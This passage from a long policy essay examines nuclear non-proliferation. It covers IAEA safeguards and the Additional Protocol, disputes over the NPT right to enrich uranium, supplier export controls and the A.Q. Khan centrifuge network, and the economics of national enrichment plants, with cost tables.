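The plant described above separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, with an uncertainty of 80 kg. If the operator balances the books every month instead of every year, about 670 kg passes through in each period and the typical error falls to 6.7 kg, which is less than one significant quantity. But inspectors also have to avoid false accusations. If they limit false alarms to 5 percent, they can catch a theft 95 percent of the time only when the missing amount is at least about 3.3 times the typical error, or 22 kg, which is nearly three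 significant quantities. The accounts alone therefore cannot reliably reveal the theft of a single significant quantity, though cameras and continuous monitoring of the process help.

Accounting also depends on what a country has declared, and in Iraq this was the greater weakness. Iraq was a member of the treaty, and inspectors visited its declared research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year without finding anything seriously wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council discovered a large secret enrichment programme. It relied mainly on electromagnetic separation, a Manhattan Project method that most specialists considered obsolete. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors did not routinely enter. The IAEA had the right to request special inspections elsewhere in a country, but had never done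 so to look for an undeclared site. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had also begun a crash effort to make a bomb from the HEU in its reactor fuel, which inspectors had been counting correctly.

Governments agreed on the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to the safeguards agreement, in 1997, after the discoveries in Iraq and suspicions about North Korea. According to the Arms Control Association, inspections under the older agreements apply only where there is nuclear material. Under the protocol, inspectors may also visit uranium mines, research laboratories and the workshops that make centrifuges. They can ask for access at short notice, follow up inconsistencies at undeclared sites and take environmental samples over a wide area. The country must also report its fuel-cycle research and relevant imports. Access to workshops is especially useful for finding small hidden enrichment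 plants, because someone has to make the centrifuges before a plant can use them.

By 2026, 144 states and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear body, had ratified additional protocols. Brazil and Argentina, which both enrich uranium, had not. They rely on a joint accounting agency as well as the IAEA. Iran applied the protocol under its 2015 nuclear deal and stopped in 2021. The United States dropped its demand that Saudi Arabia adopt the protocol and accepted a narrower substitute in 2026.

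None of these rights helps if a government keeps the inspectors out. In late April 2026 Iran had still not let them into the sites the United States bombed in June 2025, according to WSB-TV's *US and Iran clash over Tehran's nuclear program*.

### How far the "inalienable right" goes

Iran takes the broadest view of Article IV. In a March 2026 working paper, it claims the right to all peaceful nuclear technology, including enrichment and reprocessing, "without any condition or discrimination", as quoted in *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy' Dilemma?* (2026) from MP-IDSA, an Indian defence think tank. A month later, its delegate demanded recognition of "an inherent right to a full national nuclear fuel cycle", according to *Iran General Statement at the NPT Review Conference* (2026) from Iran's Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna. The non-aligned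 members, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, more cautiously claim a sovereign right to choose their own fuel-cycle policies, in line with their obligations under the treaty.

Lawyers interpret a treaty by first reading its text in light of its purpose and what its members later agreed and did. They turn to the negotiating history mainly to settle what remains unclear.

The treaty's text gives Iran some support. Article III regulates exports to non-nuclear-weapon states, for peaceful purposes, of equipment for the "processing, use or production" of special fissionable material, a term that covers plutonium and enriched uranium. Reactors explain part of that wording, since they make plutonium. But it would be odd for the drafters to regulate trade in equipment for processing such material if they had meant to ban the buyers from using that equipment.

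But the text contradicts Iran's phrase "without any condition", because the right applies only in conformity with Articles I and II. In 1995 the members agreed to add Article III to that list, which makes safeguards a condition too. Article IV also opens with "Nothing in this Treaty shall be interpreted as affecting" the right, which is language drafters use to preserve a freedom that countries already have. A country with a freedom to enrich can object if someone forbids it to build a plant, but it cannot demand that someone sell it one. The promise of the "fullest possible exchange" goes further, though the word "possible" gives sellers considerable discretion.

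Two American critics, the lawyer Eldon Greenberg and Henry Sokolski, who runs a non-proliferation think tank in Washington, read Article IV much more narrowly. They argue that it protects an activity only if inspectors can safeguard it effectively and it has a real peaceful purpose. In their view, Article III exists to prevent diversion, and a safeguard that detects diversion only after the material has been made into a bomb fails to do that. Inspectors might have only a few weeks to detect the diversion of separated plutonium before it is used in a bomb. The critics also argue that a country with a few reactors has no convincing civilian reason to make its own fuel, because it could buy fuel more cheaply abroad.

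This is a serious argument about policy, but the negotiating history counts against it as a reading of the treaty. In July 1968 William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, told the Senate that enriching uranium for a peaceful programme would not violate Article II if safeguards covered it. He said much the same about stockpiling bomb-usable material and developing reactors that run on plutonium. Foster was explaining the treaty to the senators who were being asked to approve it, and his government had written much of the text. He also said that evidence of a weapons purpose would count against a country, which supports the critics' point about purpose but not their point about safeguards.

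The negotiating history supports Sokolski better on what suppliers owe. He points out that several countries, including Mexico and Spain, wanted to oblige suppliers to share technology for the whole fuel cycle, and that the negotiators rejected this. That is good evidence against a right to receive enrichment technology, but it has little bearing on whether a country may build its own.

Governments have behaved much as Foster described. On 4 March 1970, the day before the NPT came into force, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed an agreement to enrich uranium together. Urenco, the company that grew out of it, has plants in Germany and the Netherlands. Japan and Brazil also enrich uranium. The United States has accepted all of this and licensed Urenco to build a plant in New Mexico. If only activities that passed the critics' test were lawful, the United States would have had to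 object to what some of its closest allies were doing, above all to Japan's plans for large-scale reprocessing.

American officials instead hold that the treaty contains no specific right to enrich. In 2005 the United States told the other members that the right in Article IV was conditional, and in 2013 its chief negotiator with Iran, Wendy Sherman, told senators that the article did not mention enrichment. She was right about the wording, but the lack of a specific right does not make enrichment illegal. The Arms Control Association, which strongly opposes Saudi enrichment, accepts that Saudi Arabia can legally enrich under safeguards.

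The freedom has limits in practice. In 2006, after the IAEA had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, the Security Council ordered it to suspend enrichment, and UN members must obey such orders. Iran called the order unlawful. In 2015 the council endorsed a deal that let Iran enrich to 3.67 percent, and it encouraged other countries to cooperate with Iran's civilian programme (resolution excerpted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Iran regards the deal as recognition of its right to enrich. But the council also wrote that the deal set no precedent for other countries or for the treaty, so it is weak evidence of what Article IV means.

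### What the members have agreed

Members review the treaty about every five years and try to adopt a final document by consensus. They last agreed on a substantive one in 2010. That year's action plan called on members to respect each country's choices in the peaceful use of nuclear energy and not jeopardise its "fuel-cycle policies". Iran cites the final documents of 1985, 2000 and 2010 as proof that its right under the treaty includes enrichment.

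The 2010 wording supports the position of Iran and the non-aligned states. Every member, including the United States, accepted the wording, and a policy on the fuel cycle can hardly exclude the decision whether to enrich. But respecting a country's choice to enrich requires much less of other states than helping it do so. The same sentence also protects countries' cooperation agreements, and a supplier can write a ban on enrichment into such an agreement.

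The 2026 conference did not resolve the matter. It ended on 22 May with no agreed document, the third failure in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States insisted on keeping language criticizing Iran, while Iran rejected it and wanted the conference to condemn the attacks on its safeguarded plants. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put his draft to the members.

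Agreement on that draft would not have settled the dispute over enrichment. The paragraph that caused most of the trouble, reproduced in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), did not mention enrichment. It called for compliance with safeguards and declared that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", which Article II already forbids. In its closing remarks, the American delegation accused Iran of enriching uranium "to levels with no civilian purpose", according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). A government can object to the purpose of Iran's enrichment without denying that Iran may enrich.

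### Who may enrich and who may not

Many countries without enrichment plants object less to the treaty than to the way suppliers apply it. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil have the same status under the NPT as the United Arab Emirates, which gave up enrichment in its 2009 agreement with the United States. Saudi Arabia argues that such terms treat members unequally (Gavito, *What to Know About the US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement*, 2026). MP-IDSA cites analysts who think that advanced industrial countries enjoy a broader "inalienable right" than others. In October 2026 Iran's envoy at the UN General Assembly accused the IAEA and the Security Council of "blatant hypocrisy", according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*No state can rewrite NPT to undermine Tehran's right to nuclear energy*, 2026).

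Defenders of the policy reply that nobody has taken a right away. The Emirates signed a contract and got American cooperation in return, and a country that dislikes the terms can refuse them. This is a reasonable legal answer, since a country may agree not to use a freedom it has, but it is less persuasive on fairness, because Washington never asked Germany or Japan to make the same commitment.

A second defence is that countries' past conduct justifies treating them differently. Iran hid nuclear work from inspectors for years, and its neighbours have good reason to want more from it than a declaration. But the Emirates had hidden nothing, and they accepted the Additional Protocol, which Brazil still refuses. Good behaviour only partly explains which countries have plants. Most of those countries built them early or were close to the United States.

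The better defence is that each new enrichment plant gives another government the means to make bomb material quickly and gives its neighbours a reason to want the same, whatever the record of the country that builds it. Persuading a country not to start enriching is also much easier than persuading one to dismantle an industry. These are good reasons to discourage new plants, though doing so asks countries to accept a restriction because they did not build plants earlier.

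They might accept it more readily if the five nuclear-weapon states had kept their own promises under the treaty. In 2026, according to Flatoff and Kimball, the five worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the five afterwards that they were wrong to assume other countries would keep their own promises regardless.

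A rule that treated all members equally could let each of them enrich under inspection, which would multiply the plants the policy is meant to prevent. Or it could put all enrichment under international ownership, as the American consultants proposed in 1946, but the countries that already have national plants have shown little interest in giving them up.

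## How did suppliers try to withhold the technology, and what got out?

From 1975 the exporting countries tried to agree on what they would not sell, and the United States used loans, aid, fuel and alliances to stop particular deals. They kept most buyers from getting a reprocessing plant, but lost control of centrifuge technology when a metallurgist working for a Dutch subcontractor took the designs home to Pakistan. He later sold them to others.

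### Rules for sellers

The EU Non-Proliferation Consortium notes that India's 1974 nuclear test was part of the reason suppliers wanted common rules. Competition was another reason, because a government that disliked one seller's conditions could go to a rival. France and West Germany were then negotiating to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants to several countries. NPT members had already drawn up a list of exports that required safeguards, but France had not joined the treaty. In 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began meeting privately in London. The meetings grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which now has 48 members.

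The group agreed its first guidelines in 1977 and the IAEA published them the next year, according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*. They apply to a "trigger list" of reactors, nuclear materials and equipment for enrichment, reprocessing and making heavy water. A buyer of anything on the list must promise not to use it for any nuclear explosive, accept IAEA safeguards on it, guard it against theft and ask the seller before passing it on.

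Members promised to exercise "restraint" in selling plants for the sensitive steps, but they did not ban such sales. If they did sell one, safeguards had to cover the technology as well as the equipment, so that the buyer could not build a copy and run it without inspectors. The buyer of an enrichment plant also had to agree not to enrich uranium above 20 percent uranium-235 without the seller's consent.

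The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules had two large gaps. They were not binding, and each government still issued its own export licences. They also required safeguards only on what a country bought, so a buyer could still run an uninspected plant of its own. Members closed the second gap in 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, by requiring non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material as a condition of sale. The IAEA's *NSG Part 1 Guidelines* allow exceptions only where a sale is essential for the safe operation of an existing plant.

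The United States had written the stricter rule into its law fourteen years earlier, in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. The Act also strengthened consent rights, which require a partner country to get American permission before it enriches or reprocesses material that the United States supplied, or sends it to a third country. The same applies to plutonium that forms in American fuel or in an American reactor. Since the United States enriched most of the fuel used outside the communist countries in the 1970s, these rights gave it a say over used fuel in much of the world.

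The United States could not impose its conditions on everyone. Euratom refused to give it a veto over reprocessing in western Europe, and successive US presidents waived the requirement for one every year until a new agreement took effect in 1996.

Congress also used foreign aid to discourage trade in enrichment and reprocessing equipment. The Symington amendment of 1976 cut off most economic and military aid to any country that imported or exported enrichment equipment without safeguards on all its nuclear activities. The Glenn amendment of 1977 did the same to countries that traded in reprocessing equipment and to any non-nuclear-weapon state that exploded a nuclear device. The president could waive either amendment if he thought other interests mattered more.

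### Four countries under pressure

South Korea agreed in 1975 to buy a small reprocessing plant from France. President Park Chung-hee had begun secret work on nuclear weapons after the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops from his country. American officials held up the financing for a power reactor and warned that the reprocessing plant would endanger the whole alliance. Canada, which was selling South Korea a Candu reactor, also pressed Park. He gave up the French plant in January 1976. South Korean scientists later separated a tiny amount of plutonium without telling the IAEA, which learned of it in 2004, but the country never built a reprocessing plant.

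Taiwan was working on its own small reprocessing laboratory, near a Canadian-supplied research reactor of the same type as India's CIRUS. It relied on the United States for reactor fuel and protection against China. In September 1976 its government promised Washington that it would not reprocess, and in 1977, under threat of losing American nuclear cooperation, it agreed to dismantle the laboratory. It tried again in the 1980s. Chang Hsien-yi, who held a senior post at Taiwan's nuclear research institute, was a CIA informant, and in 1988 the United States made Taiwan close the reactor as well.

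Pakistan ordered a much larger French plant, at Chashma. In August 1976 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger offered Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto attack aircraft if he would cancel the order, and warned that Congress would cut off aid if he didn't. Bhutto refused. The United States stopped aid in 1977, and France withdrew from the contract in 1978, though by then its engineers had handed over most of the plans. The United States restored the aid, then cut it again in April 1979 after learning that Pakistan was building centrifuges. Eight months later Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. The United States needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan resistance, so in 1981 Congress set the Symington amendment aside and President Reagan promised Pakistan $3.2 billion in aid.

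In Brazil's case the United States had to put pressure on the seller, a rich ally. In June 1975 West Germany agreed to supply Brazil with up to eight power reactors, an enrichment plant and a pilot reprocessing plant. Vice-President Walter Mondale went to Bonn in January 1977 to object, but the German government would not break its contract. The package failed for other reasons. Brazil ran short of money, finished only one of the eight reactors by 2000 and never built the reprocessing plant. The German enrichment method, which forced uranium gas through curved nozzles, turned out to use far too much electricity. Meanwhile the Brazilian navy had secretly started its own centrifuge programme, and Brazil's present enrichment plant uses the navy's machines.

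American pressure worked best on buyers that depended on the United States for their defence. South Korea and Taiwan gave way quickly, though both had strong reasons to want a bomb. Pakistan feared India more than it feared losing American aid, and after 1979 it could expect the aid anyway. Pressure on sellers had a more lasting effect. France announced in December 1976 that it would authorise no more exports of reprocessing plants, and West Germany followed in June 1977. Neither cancelled its existing contract at the time, but a country looking for its first reprocessing plant now had hardly anywhere to buy one.

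### Giving up reprocessing at home

The American government found it awkward to tell other countries that plutonium fuel was too dangerous while its own industry was preparing to use it. In October 1976 President Ford said that the United States should not go ahead with commercial reprocessing unless the world could control the risk of proliferation. In April 1977 President Carter put commercial reprocessing off indefinitely. A private company had nearly finished a large reprocessing plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, but never opened it.

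Few countries followed the United States, which had plenty of uranium and coal and so was giving up something it could easily do without. Japan and much of western Europe had little of either, and their planners saw plutonium as a way to get more energy from each tonne of imported uranium. They also suspected that Carter's policy would keep them dependent on American fuel.

Carter proposed an international study, the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, which ran from October 1977 to February 1980. Its eight working groups looked for a fuel cycle that would produce electricity without bringing countries closer to a bomb. Some arrangements made it harder to divert nuclear material to weapons, but the participants concluded that none could replace safeguards and political agreement. They did not endorse the American view that countries should give up reprocessing. France and Britain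 went on to build large new plants at La Hague and Sellafield, partly with money from foreign customers.

Japan was the hardest case for Carter. It had just completed its first reprocessing plant, at Tokai, with French help. The used fuel had come from the United States, so Japan needed American consent to reprocess it. Carter's officials first tried to stop the plant and then, in September 1977, let it start within limits. Under an agreement that took effect in 1988, the United States gave consent in advance for the whole programme, so Japan no longer had to ask each time. The Arms Control Association calls this "advanced consent". South Korea does not have it for ordinary reprocessing and has long resented the difference.

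Japan has since accumulated a great deal of plutonium and used little of it. *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) lists about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium owned by the country at the end of 2025. About 21.7 tonnes were in Britain and 12.8 tonnes in France, left over from reprocessing contracts there. The other 9.9 tonnes, more than 1,200 significant quantities, were in Japan. Japan separated no plutonium in 2025 and used none in a reactor, but the amount in the country rose by 1.3 tonnes because a shipment of MOX fuel arrived from France.

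Work began in 1993 on a much larger plant at Rokkasho, in the north of the main island, which the operator first expected to finish in 1997. By 2024 the operator had postponed completion 27 times, and the plant was still unfinished in September 2026. nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026) describes the whole recycling policy as lacking a clear path forward. At full capacity, Rokkasho could separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, nearly as much as Japan now holds in the country.

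That would be hard to reconcile with Japan's 2018 promise to reduce its stock. The Associated Press (2018) linked the promise to growing pressure from Washington, which was then trying to get North Korea to disarm. To keep the promise, Japan would have to run Rokkasho well below capacity or use MOX fuel in many more reactors.

Japan is carrying on partly because it has nowhere else to put the used fuel. The Associated Press' *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (2026) reports that Japanese reactor sites are running out of storage space and that the country has no workable plan for permanent disposal. Rokkasho's prefecture accepts used fuel on the understanding that the plant will reprocess it. If the government cancelled the plant, it might have to send the fuel back.

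Japan has met its inspection commitments. It applies the Additional Protocol, and in June 2026 the IAEA again concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material was in peaceful use. But Japan's exemption makes the American position harder to defend to countries with equally good records.

In the United States, Reagan lifted Carter's restriction on commercial reprocessing in 1981, but no company opened a plant, mainly because fresh uranium was cheaper. American civil used fuel contains about 841 tonnes of plutonium, according to figures that Japan's Cabinet Office compiled for the end of 2024. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to prepare a policy on used fuel that would consider reprocessing, and to offer companies surplus plutonium from the weapons programme as reactor fuel. That September the reactor developer Oklo announced plans for a recycling plant in Tennessee. The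 United States still had no commercial reprocessing plant in operation in 2026, but it could no longer claim to be setting an example by rejecting reprocessing.

### How the centrifuge got out

American officials worried about centrifuges long before Pakistan had any. In 1960 a State Department adviser warned that several countries might use an unclassified centrifuge "either openly or secretly", according to the National Security Archive. That year the United States persuaded Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to keep their centrifuge research secret. By then Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who had developed a simple centrifuge as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, had already rebuilt it at the University of Virginia, where his reports were not classified. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* shows that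 the commission's own staff expected secrecy to protect only the latest advances.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Europe, took those advances. In 1972 he joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for the Dutch partner in Urenco, the British-Dutch-German enrichment company. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at Urenco's site in Almelo, translating secret German documents on a new centrifuge. He wrote to Bhutto that year to offer his services, and in December 1975 he went home with centrifuge designs and the names of the companies that made the parts.

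The list of companies mattered almost as much as the designs. Pakistan's buyers went to European and American firms for special metals, vacuum valves and the devices that control a centrifuge's speed. Many of these goods had other industrial uses, and firms could legally sell them because the early trigger list covered only complete centrifuges and specially made centrifuge parts. By the mid-1980s Pakistan could make weapons-grade uranium, and in 1998 it tested nuclear weapons.

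Khan then used the same suppliers to sell enrichment technology to other countries. From 1987 his network supplied Iran with designs and components, which became the basis of its enrichment programme. In the 1990s he provided North Korea with about two dozen centrifuges. Libya ordered a complete enrichment plant from him in 1997 and also received drawings of a bomb. How much Pakistan's leaders knew is still in dispute.

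Montgomery describes the network's collapse in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*. American and British intelligence agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping equipment to Libya. They had penetrated the network so thoroughly that they could follow parts from the factory to a German-owned ship, the BBC China, which was intercepted in October 2003. Libya gave up its programme two months later. Khan confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day.

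### Bush tries to fix the number

A week after Khan's confession, President George W. Bush proposed that NSG members refuse to sell enrichment or reprocessing equipment to any country that did not already have a full-scale, working plant. Countries that gave up enrichment and reprocessing would get reliable supplies of reactor fuel at a reasonable price. The only test would be whether a country already had a plant, so nobody would have to judge which governments were trustworthy.

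Other governments disliked this simplicity because the proposal would have permanently divided countries that had built plants early from those that had not. Some of the countries without plants were America's friends. Canada mines a great deal of uranium and wanted to keep the option of enriching it. South Africa, Argentina and Australia also became newly interested in enrichment while the proposal was under discussion, since a country that waited might be permanently excluded. The NSG decides by consensus, so a few objections were enough to block the proposal. The big industrial countries in the G8 agreed only to hold back new sales a year at a time.

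By 2008 the United States had accepted that the group would have to set criteria instead. Members did not agree on them until June 2011, and Hibbs (2011) called the result a "patchwork compromise" between those most worried about proliferation and those afraid of discrimination. According to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on New Rules on Sensitive Nuclear Trade* (2011), the criteria allow sales only to countries that comply with their non-proliferation obligations and meet agreed standards of safeguards and safety. For instance, a buyer must belong to the NPT and have its own export controls.

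The buyer should also have the Additional Protocol in force. Brazil and Argentina, both NSG members, refused to accept the protocol, so the group allowed a regional accounting system like theirs as a substitute for the time being.

For enrichment, the members agreed to sell plants where possible as "black boxes". The supplier installs sealed machines, and the buyer operates the plant without learning how to make more of them. Urenco and its French competitor Orano already worked this way, and French and American enrichment companies have used Urenco centrifuges without access to the design. A black box protects the technology only from the buyer, and only if the buyer's government does not seize the plant. It would not have stopped Khan, who took the designs while working for one of the supplier's subcontractors.

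### Could countries build centrifuges without help?

All these controls are based on the assumption that a country without foreign technology will struggle to enrich uranium. Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that this has not been true for decades. Kemp, a nuclear engineering professor at MIT who had advised the State Department, thinks nearly any country could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials.

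He means the Zippe-type centrifuge of the 1960s. A centrifuge separates more uranium if its rotor is longer and spins faster, but a long rotor bends and shakes at certain speeds. Urenco solved this in its more advanced "supercritical" machines with flexible joints and very precise manufacturing. A basic "subcritical" centrifuge is short enough to avoid the problem, but it does much less separation. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* gives the output of Urenco's early subcritical models as 1 SWU a year or less, against almost 100 for its best machines by 2004. At 1 SWU each, a country would need about 5,800 centrifuges to make one significant quantity in a year, but this inefficiency does not matter much to a government that wants only a few bombs.

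Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he had studied 21 centrifuge programmes, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, and used formerly secret American and British studies. More than a dozen countries, among them Italy and Sweden, had developed the technology independently. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 did so with minimal technical and human resources, while Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts 13 of 20 that had no outside help. Kemp found that technology had stopped being a real barrier in the 1970s and 1980s. The remaining difficulty was running a research programme competently, which Libya and possibly Iraq failed to do.

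His most awkward finding for defenders of export controls is his estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge design from Khan's stolen plans, while countries that developed a subcritical machine by themselves took two years on average. Pakistan had dropped a simpler design to pursue the one Khan brought home, which was difficult and which Urenco itself had abandoned.

Albright, who has tracked nuclear smuggling for decades, and his coauthors Stricker and Wood read the history differently. In *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade* (2013), they say that almost all of the roughly two dozen countries that had sought or obtained nuclear weapons in the previous fifty years depended significantly on foreign supplies. They expected developing countries to keep relying on smuggling, and wanted tighter controls, government watch lists of key goods, and more seizures at sea and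 in port.

Both accounts can be true, because Kemp describes what countries could do, while Albright and his colleagues describe what most weapon-seekers did. But Kemp's case is seriously weakened because Italy and Sweden were industrial countries working without much interference, and because a country with a working centrifuge still has much to do before it has a plant. An American study in 1960 identified connecting large numbers of machines, and keeping them running together, as a major part of the time needed to build one. A poor country working in secret might take much longer than two years.

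Montgomery replies that the imports themselves made the programmes easier to stop. Khan's customers bought incomplete plans, used parts and a poor design, and they lacked the practical experience of the engineers who had made it work. Because they all wanted similar components, intelligence agencies learned from their orders what to look for. Knowledge of the machines later helped the United States and Israel sabotage Iran's centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer virus. Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges was a net success for non-proliferation. That is convincing for Libya but too generous overall, because Pakistan got its bomb, and North Korea chose a better Pakistani design and was probably making the parts itself by 2009.

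The warning also depends on governments continuing to buy abroad. Export controls make that slower and riskier, and a government that has studied Khan's customers might well decide to build a simple machine at home, where outsiders would notice far less. Kemp would keep the controls. He thinks they still limit access to high-performance centrifuges and to other routes to a bomb, and can make things worse for a badly run programme. Some newer methods are hard even for rich countries. Acton, in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, presents the American laser enrichment effort as a cautionary case, since it cost more than $2 billion over 27 years before its owner gave up.

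For basic centrifuges, Kemp would put more effort into addressing the reasons governments want weapons, such as fear of their neighbours and a desire for status. The cases of South Korea and Taiwan support his view. Both had capable engineers and could probably have built small reprocessing plants eventually. They stopped because the United States threatened to withdraw protection they needed more than plutonium, and that threat would have been just as strong if they had been able to make every part themselves.

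## What does a country lose by buying its fuel?

Suppliers seldom had to make threats like those the United States made to South Korea and Taiwan. Most countries with reactors buy enriched uranium and leave their used fuel unreprocessed because it is cheaper. Enrichment costs about a twentieth of what a reactor earns, and a country with only a few reactors would pay more to do it at home. Reprocessing costs more than the recovered fuel is worth. Governments that want their own plants therefore mostly have reasons other than saving money.

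### Enrichment as a share of a reactor's income

The 1-gigawatt reactor in the earlier example needs 137,000 SWU a year and produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours of electricity. The spot price, which applies to one-off purchases, averaged $200 per SWU at the end of June 2026, according to Urenco's *Half year 2026 unaudited financial results* (2026). At that price, the reactor's enrichment would cost $27.4 million a year. Operators with older long-term contracts pay less. American reactor owners paid an average of $108.70 per SWU in 2025, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026). That price would reduce the annual cost to $14.9 million.

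The reactor's earnings depend on the price of electricity. The World Nuclear Association's *Economics of Nuclear Power* quotes estimates of the lifetime cost of nuclear electricity, at a 7 percent discount rate, from $42 per megawatt-hour in Russia to $102 in Slovakia. If its electricity sold for $70 per megawatt-hour, near the middle of that range, the reactor would earn $553 million a year.

| Price per SWU | Enrichment bill per year | Share of income at $42 per MWh | At $70 | At $102 |
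|---|---|---|---|---|
| $108.70 (US average, 2025) | $14.9 million | 4.5% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| $200 (spot, June 2026) | $27.4 million | 8.3% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| $400 (spot price doubled) | $54.8 million | 16.5% | 9.9% | 6.8% |

If the spot price of enrichment doubled, the electricity would cost about a third of a cent more per kilowatt-hour. The operator could avoid some of that increase by buying more natural uranium and having the plant extract less uranium-235 from it. If the tails contained 0.30 percent uranium-235 instead of 0.25, each kilogram of fuel would take one more kilogram of natural uranium but 0.64 fewer SWU. American reactor owners paid about $152 per kilogram of natural uranium in 2025. At $200 per SWU, the change would save $128 on enrichment, which is less than the extra uranium would cost. At $400 it would save $256, more than enough to cover the uranium.

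The spot price of enrichment nearly quadrupled in five years, from the $55 per SWU that the World Nuclear Association used for September 2021. The increase adds about $20 million a year to the example reactor's costs, or 3.6 percent of its income if it sells electricity at $70 per megawatt-hour.

A rough check using one enrichment company's revenue gives a similar share. Urenco's *Annual report and accounts 2025* puts the company's revenue at €2.1 billion and estimates that its enrichment capacity supports 750 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. At $70 per megawatt-hour, that electricity is worth about $52 billion, more than twenty times Urenco's revenue. Enrichment's share of investment is even smaller. The World Nuclear Association expects governments' nuclear plans to require $5.8 trillion between 2025 and 2050, of which $99 billion, less than 2 percent, is for enrichment.

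These shares measure only what enrichment costs, and a reactor that runs on enriched fuel would produce nothing without it. A country that buys enrichment loses only the amount by which the seller's price exceeds what it would have spent enriching uranium itself, not the whole $27 million. For a country with one or two reactors, enriching at home usually costs more than buying.

### Why small plants cost more

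*Economic and Non-Proliferation Policy Considerations of Uranium Enrichment in Brazil and Argentina* (Short, Weimar and colleagues, 2008), written for the US Department of Energy, estimates what enrichment would cost at four possible sizes of Brazil's centrifuge plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. The table gives these estimates in 2006 dollars and adds the number of 1-gigawatt reactors a plant of each size could supply.

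| Capacity, SWU a year | Reactors supplied | Capital cost per SWU | Labour | Electricity and repairs | Total per SWU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 114,000 | fewer than 1 | $103 | $37 | $23 | $164 |
| 350,000 | 2 to 3 | $84 | $20 | $21 | $125 |
| 1,266,000 | 9 | $53 | $10 | $17 | $80 |
| 3,000,000 | 22 | $42 | $6 | $16 | $64 |

An enrichment plant's electricity cost per SWU is the same at every size, because a large plant mostly has more of the same machines as a small one. Larger plants save on everything else. A plant needs guards, a control room, a licence and trained engineers whether it has one hall of centrifuges or ten, so later halls cost much less than the first.

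The big suppliers are well down this curve. Short and colleagues cite $57 per SWU for Urenco's American plant and $60 to $70 for modern centrifuge plants generally, including those Urenco and Areva (now Orano) were then building. The estimate for Russia was only $22 to $48, but it covered just repairs, labour and electricity at plants that had long since paid for themselves. Suppliers have since grown further. Orano is enlarging its French plant from 7.5 million to 10 million SWU a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026).

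The number of reactors needed to justify a national enrichment plant depends on the price it has to beat. Adjusted for the roughly 60 percent rise in American consumer prices since 2006, enrichment at the four plants in the table would cost about $260, $200, $130 and $100 per SWU today. At the 2026 spot price, a plant supplying two or three reactors would roughly break even. At the average price American reactor owners paid in 2025, it would need to supply nearly twenty. Ten is a sensible rule of thumb, because a plant that size gets most of the savings from scale, while a government that builds a smaller one is relying on prices still being high when it opens. The estimates assume that Brazil could successfully scale up its own design.

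Buyers face a concentrated industry. In *Market Power in Uranium Enrichment*, Rothwell (2009) argued that the four dominant firms benefited both from economies of scale and from governments that kept out new competitors in the name of non-proliferation. He wrote that if such an industry operated within a single country, the state would regulate or nationalise it. His point has some force at a price of $200 per SWU, which is about twice the inflation-adjusted cost of enrichment at a large plant. The difference would cost the example reactor about $13 million a year, or a little over 2 percent of its income. But a country with one reactor could not avoid that expense by building its own plant, because its enrichment would cost even more.

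### Brazil pays for a plant it does not need

Brazil opened its Resende enrichment plant in 2006 with a capacity of about 4,000 separative work units (SWU) a year, after spending roughly 300 million reais. It planned to reach 114,000 SWU, about 60 percent of what its two reactors needed. In *Why is Brazil enriching uranium?*, Cabrera-Palmer and Rothwell (2008) concluded that the plant was unlikely to compete internationally but would secure the country's fuel and let it expand after 2020, when it hoped to have seven more reactors.

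Brazil never got the seven reactors. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Brazil* lists two in operation, which supplied 2 percent of the country's electricity in 2025, and one under construction. Brazil and Japan together had only about 100,000 SWU a year of enrichment capacity in 2022, according to the association.

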